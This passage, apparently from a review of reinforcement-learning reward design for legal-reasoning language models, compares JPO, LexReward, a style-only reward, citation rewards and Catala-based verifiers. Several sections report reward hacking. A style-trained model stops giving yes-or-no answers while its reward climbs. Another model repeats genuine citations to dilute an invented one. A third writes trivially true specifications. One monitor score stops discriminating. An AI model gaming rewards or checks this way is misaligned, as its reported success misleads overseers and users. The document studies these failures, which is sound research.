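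The study did not remove individual reward tasks or compare rewarding verdicts with rewarding reasoning. It therefore shows that the whole pipeline works on these tests, but not which reward was responsible or whether the models skip fewer elements of an offence.

### Rewards that miss the neighbouring offence

Two other Chinese projects reward the reasoning more directly. One of them, *JPO*, rewards the model for giving the correct articles, charge and sentence, for including four reasoning steps of a minimum length, and for keeping the steps consistent with each other. Legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 test cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72.

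One of the consistency scores comes from a simple classifier that uses an article's frequency in past cases to estimate how likely it is given the facts. Because there are 80 thefts for every snatching, a correct article on snatching could score poorly. The reward for the right charge works against this bias. *JPO* concedes that its rewards do not capture why a neighbouring charge should be excluded, which is the main difficulty with similar offences.

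*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for style, for content (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and for the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning. Each reward improved the quality it was meant to measure, and together they worked better than rewards for the outcome alone. The judge underlying the content scores had no reference answer, so it would have to detect without help that a solution never mentions conscious exploitation.

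### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Style is much easier to score than reasoning. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, using a reward that scored only style. The reward rose with the number of citations and legal terms and with the length of the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

During training, the average reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

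| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers that stated yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when the model stated yes or no | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

After training, the model mostly stopped giving direct answers. When asked about a contract clause, the untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model's response explained at length what happens when part of a contract is invalid, but did not include a yes or no.

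The model gave 23 correct answers out of 35 (65.7%), which is limited evidence that it could still solve the tasks. On a smaller set of questions, only one of its five answers was correct.

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that abstaining is the best strategy under any such reward if abstaining carries no penalty. But adding "Answer: Yes" to a long text would not lower the reward, so the reward gives the model no reason either to answer or to avoid answering. In this experiment, the length limit probably led to the missing answers. The reward gave credit for up to about 308 words, while the software cut every text off after 256 tokens. The required answer came last, so a model that wrote as much as possible had its answer cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell a learnt habit of abstaining from answers that the limit cut off. Testing the same model with a higher limit would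 settle the question.

The proposed fix is to reward correct answers, penalise missing ones and put the answer first. The bonus for correctness would have to exceed 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the texts in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

Penalising every abstention would also penalise good legal opinions, which sometimes have to leave a point open. A's motive is unknown, for example, so a solution should leave it open but still reach a verdict. The reward should therefore penalise a missing verdict but give credit for "not stated" where the case does not provide the fact.

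Monitoring also failed. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, so it came close to its maximum for almost every answer and no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. A citation-format check accepted all 12 case names that the program extracted from one set of answers, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

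### Padding an answer with real citations

Sahoo and Shenk also suggest rewarding only citations that exist in a database. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can exploit that kind of reward too. The reward in that paper was the share of statute citations that were genuine. If one of three citations is invented, the share is 67%. Repeating a genuine citation nine more times raises it to 92% (11 of 12), even though the invented one is still there.

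The trained model did much the same.

| Training | Citation reward | Score for choosing statutes | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Then GRPO with a permanent citation reward | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Then GRPO with a temporary citation reward | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the team used its own method for balancing rewards. Rewards for the final task, such as naming the right charge, stay on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards, for matters such as format, style and genuine citations, are used one at a time. The software regularly tests the model on separate cases. If the best result has not improved over several tests, the software switches off the current auxiliary reward, restores the best version of the model so far and turns on the next reward.

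This limited the padding but did not remove its cause. Counting each statute only once would be a simpler fix for this trick. But the team's method does not require anyone to foresee the trick, as long as the test on separate cases measures the right thing.

In the study's supervised fine-tuning data, the chains of thought are about four times as long as the final answers, so the answers have little influence on the usual loss. Hu, Xiao and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over the chain of thought and the answer separately and gave both averages equal weight. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-8B's average score in a test of Chinese judgments.

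| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.641 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.740 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 0.767 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, then GRPO with task rewards only | 0.768 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, then GRPO with all rewards at once | 0.767 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, then GRPO with rewards in turn | 0.779 |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Plain GRPO added almost nothing, and applying the rewards in turn added about one point out of 100. But on another test of predicting charges, the full method scored 0.666, compared with 0.613 after fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning may help more with choosing between offences than it does on average.

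The trained model's reasoning also beat DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of comparisons for helpfulness, up from 18% for the untrained model. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview judged these comparisons and had also supplied two of the auxiliary rewards during training. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect Gemini's preferences, although its verdicts matched those of legally trained annotators 84% of the time.

### A program that checks the law

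A formal verifier is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated rules. Heydari and Leowald want to use one as the source of rewards. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. Catala represents a statute as general rules with exceptions, and reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once. The verifier would then reward the translation in three tiers:

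- full marks if the program is well formed and passes tests taken from legal commentaries and worked examples;
- partial credit if it is well formed but fails a test;
- nothing if it is not well formed.

Deadlines under the German Civil Code suit this approach because each step follows from a fixed rule and a program can check the result completely. Suppose a letter arrives on Saturday, 31 January 2026 and starts a one-month period for a reply. The day of arrival doesn't count, so the period begins on 1 February. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March.

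Most questions in the case of A and B are different.

| Question | What a verifier can decide |
|---|---|
| Does the solution address every element? | Yes, once someone has listed the elements |
| Does murder follow from the findings? | Yes |
| Did A see that B was asleep? | Only whether the solution contains a finding on this |
| Is a sleeping person unsuspecting? | Only if someone has entered the courts' answer as a rule |
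| Should perfidy also require a breach of trust? | No |

Heydari and Leowald make the same distinction. For questions that need judgement, their verifier would ensure only that each one comes up at the right stage of the solution and that the conclusions follow from the answers.

They expect the verifiable part of the law to grow, because each precedent settles another question. For example, the Federal Court's view that people who lie down to sleep are unsuspecting could become a rule in the program. But the argument depends on binding precedent, which is much stronger in American law than in German law. Precedents also leave some cases unsettled. Someone who nods off at a desk has neither lain down to sleep nor fallen unconscious, so a person would have to decide that case for the program.

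Experience with software suggests that a model can game a sound verifier, although Heydari and Leowald argue that it cannot. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program does, rewarding it when the verifier confirmed them. The model learnt to write descriptions so weak that they were trivially true, and the researchers had to add another reward for stronger ones. In law, a program that treats every intentional killing as murder would pass all its tests if they contained only murders. The tests would also need cases such as the one in which B is awake and forewarned.

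A verifier also cannot check whether the program states the law correctly. If someone encodes the wrong rule, the verifier will confirm wrong conclusions. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this problem and want to reduce it with more tests and expert review. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, but such code can still contain the wrong rule.

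Nobody has yet tested their system against ordinary legal models. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic problems in everyday language. It translates each problem into premises and a claim P for the proof checker Lean. The model then tries to prove P on one path and its negation on another. A version of GRPO gives each path its own advantage, so training can reward sound reasoning separately from the final answer.

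The hard part of a criminal case is establishing the premises, which are given in a logic problem. The reward that Heydari and Leowald propose would train a model to translate statutes into programs, so the model would get no direct practice in matching facts to the elements of an offence.
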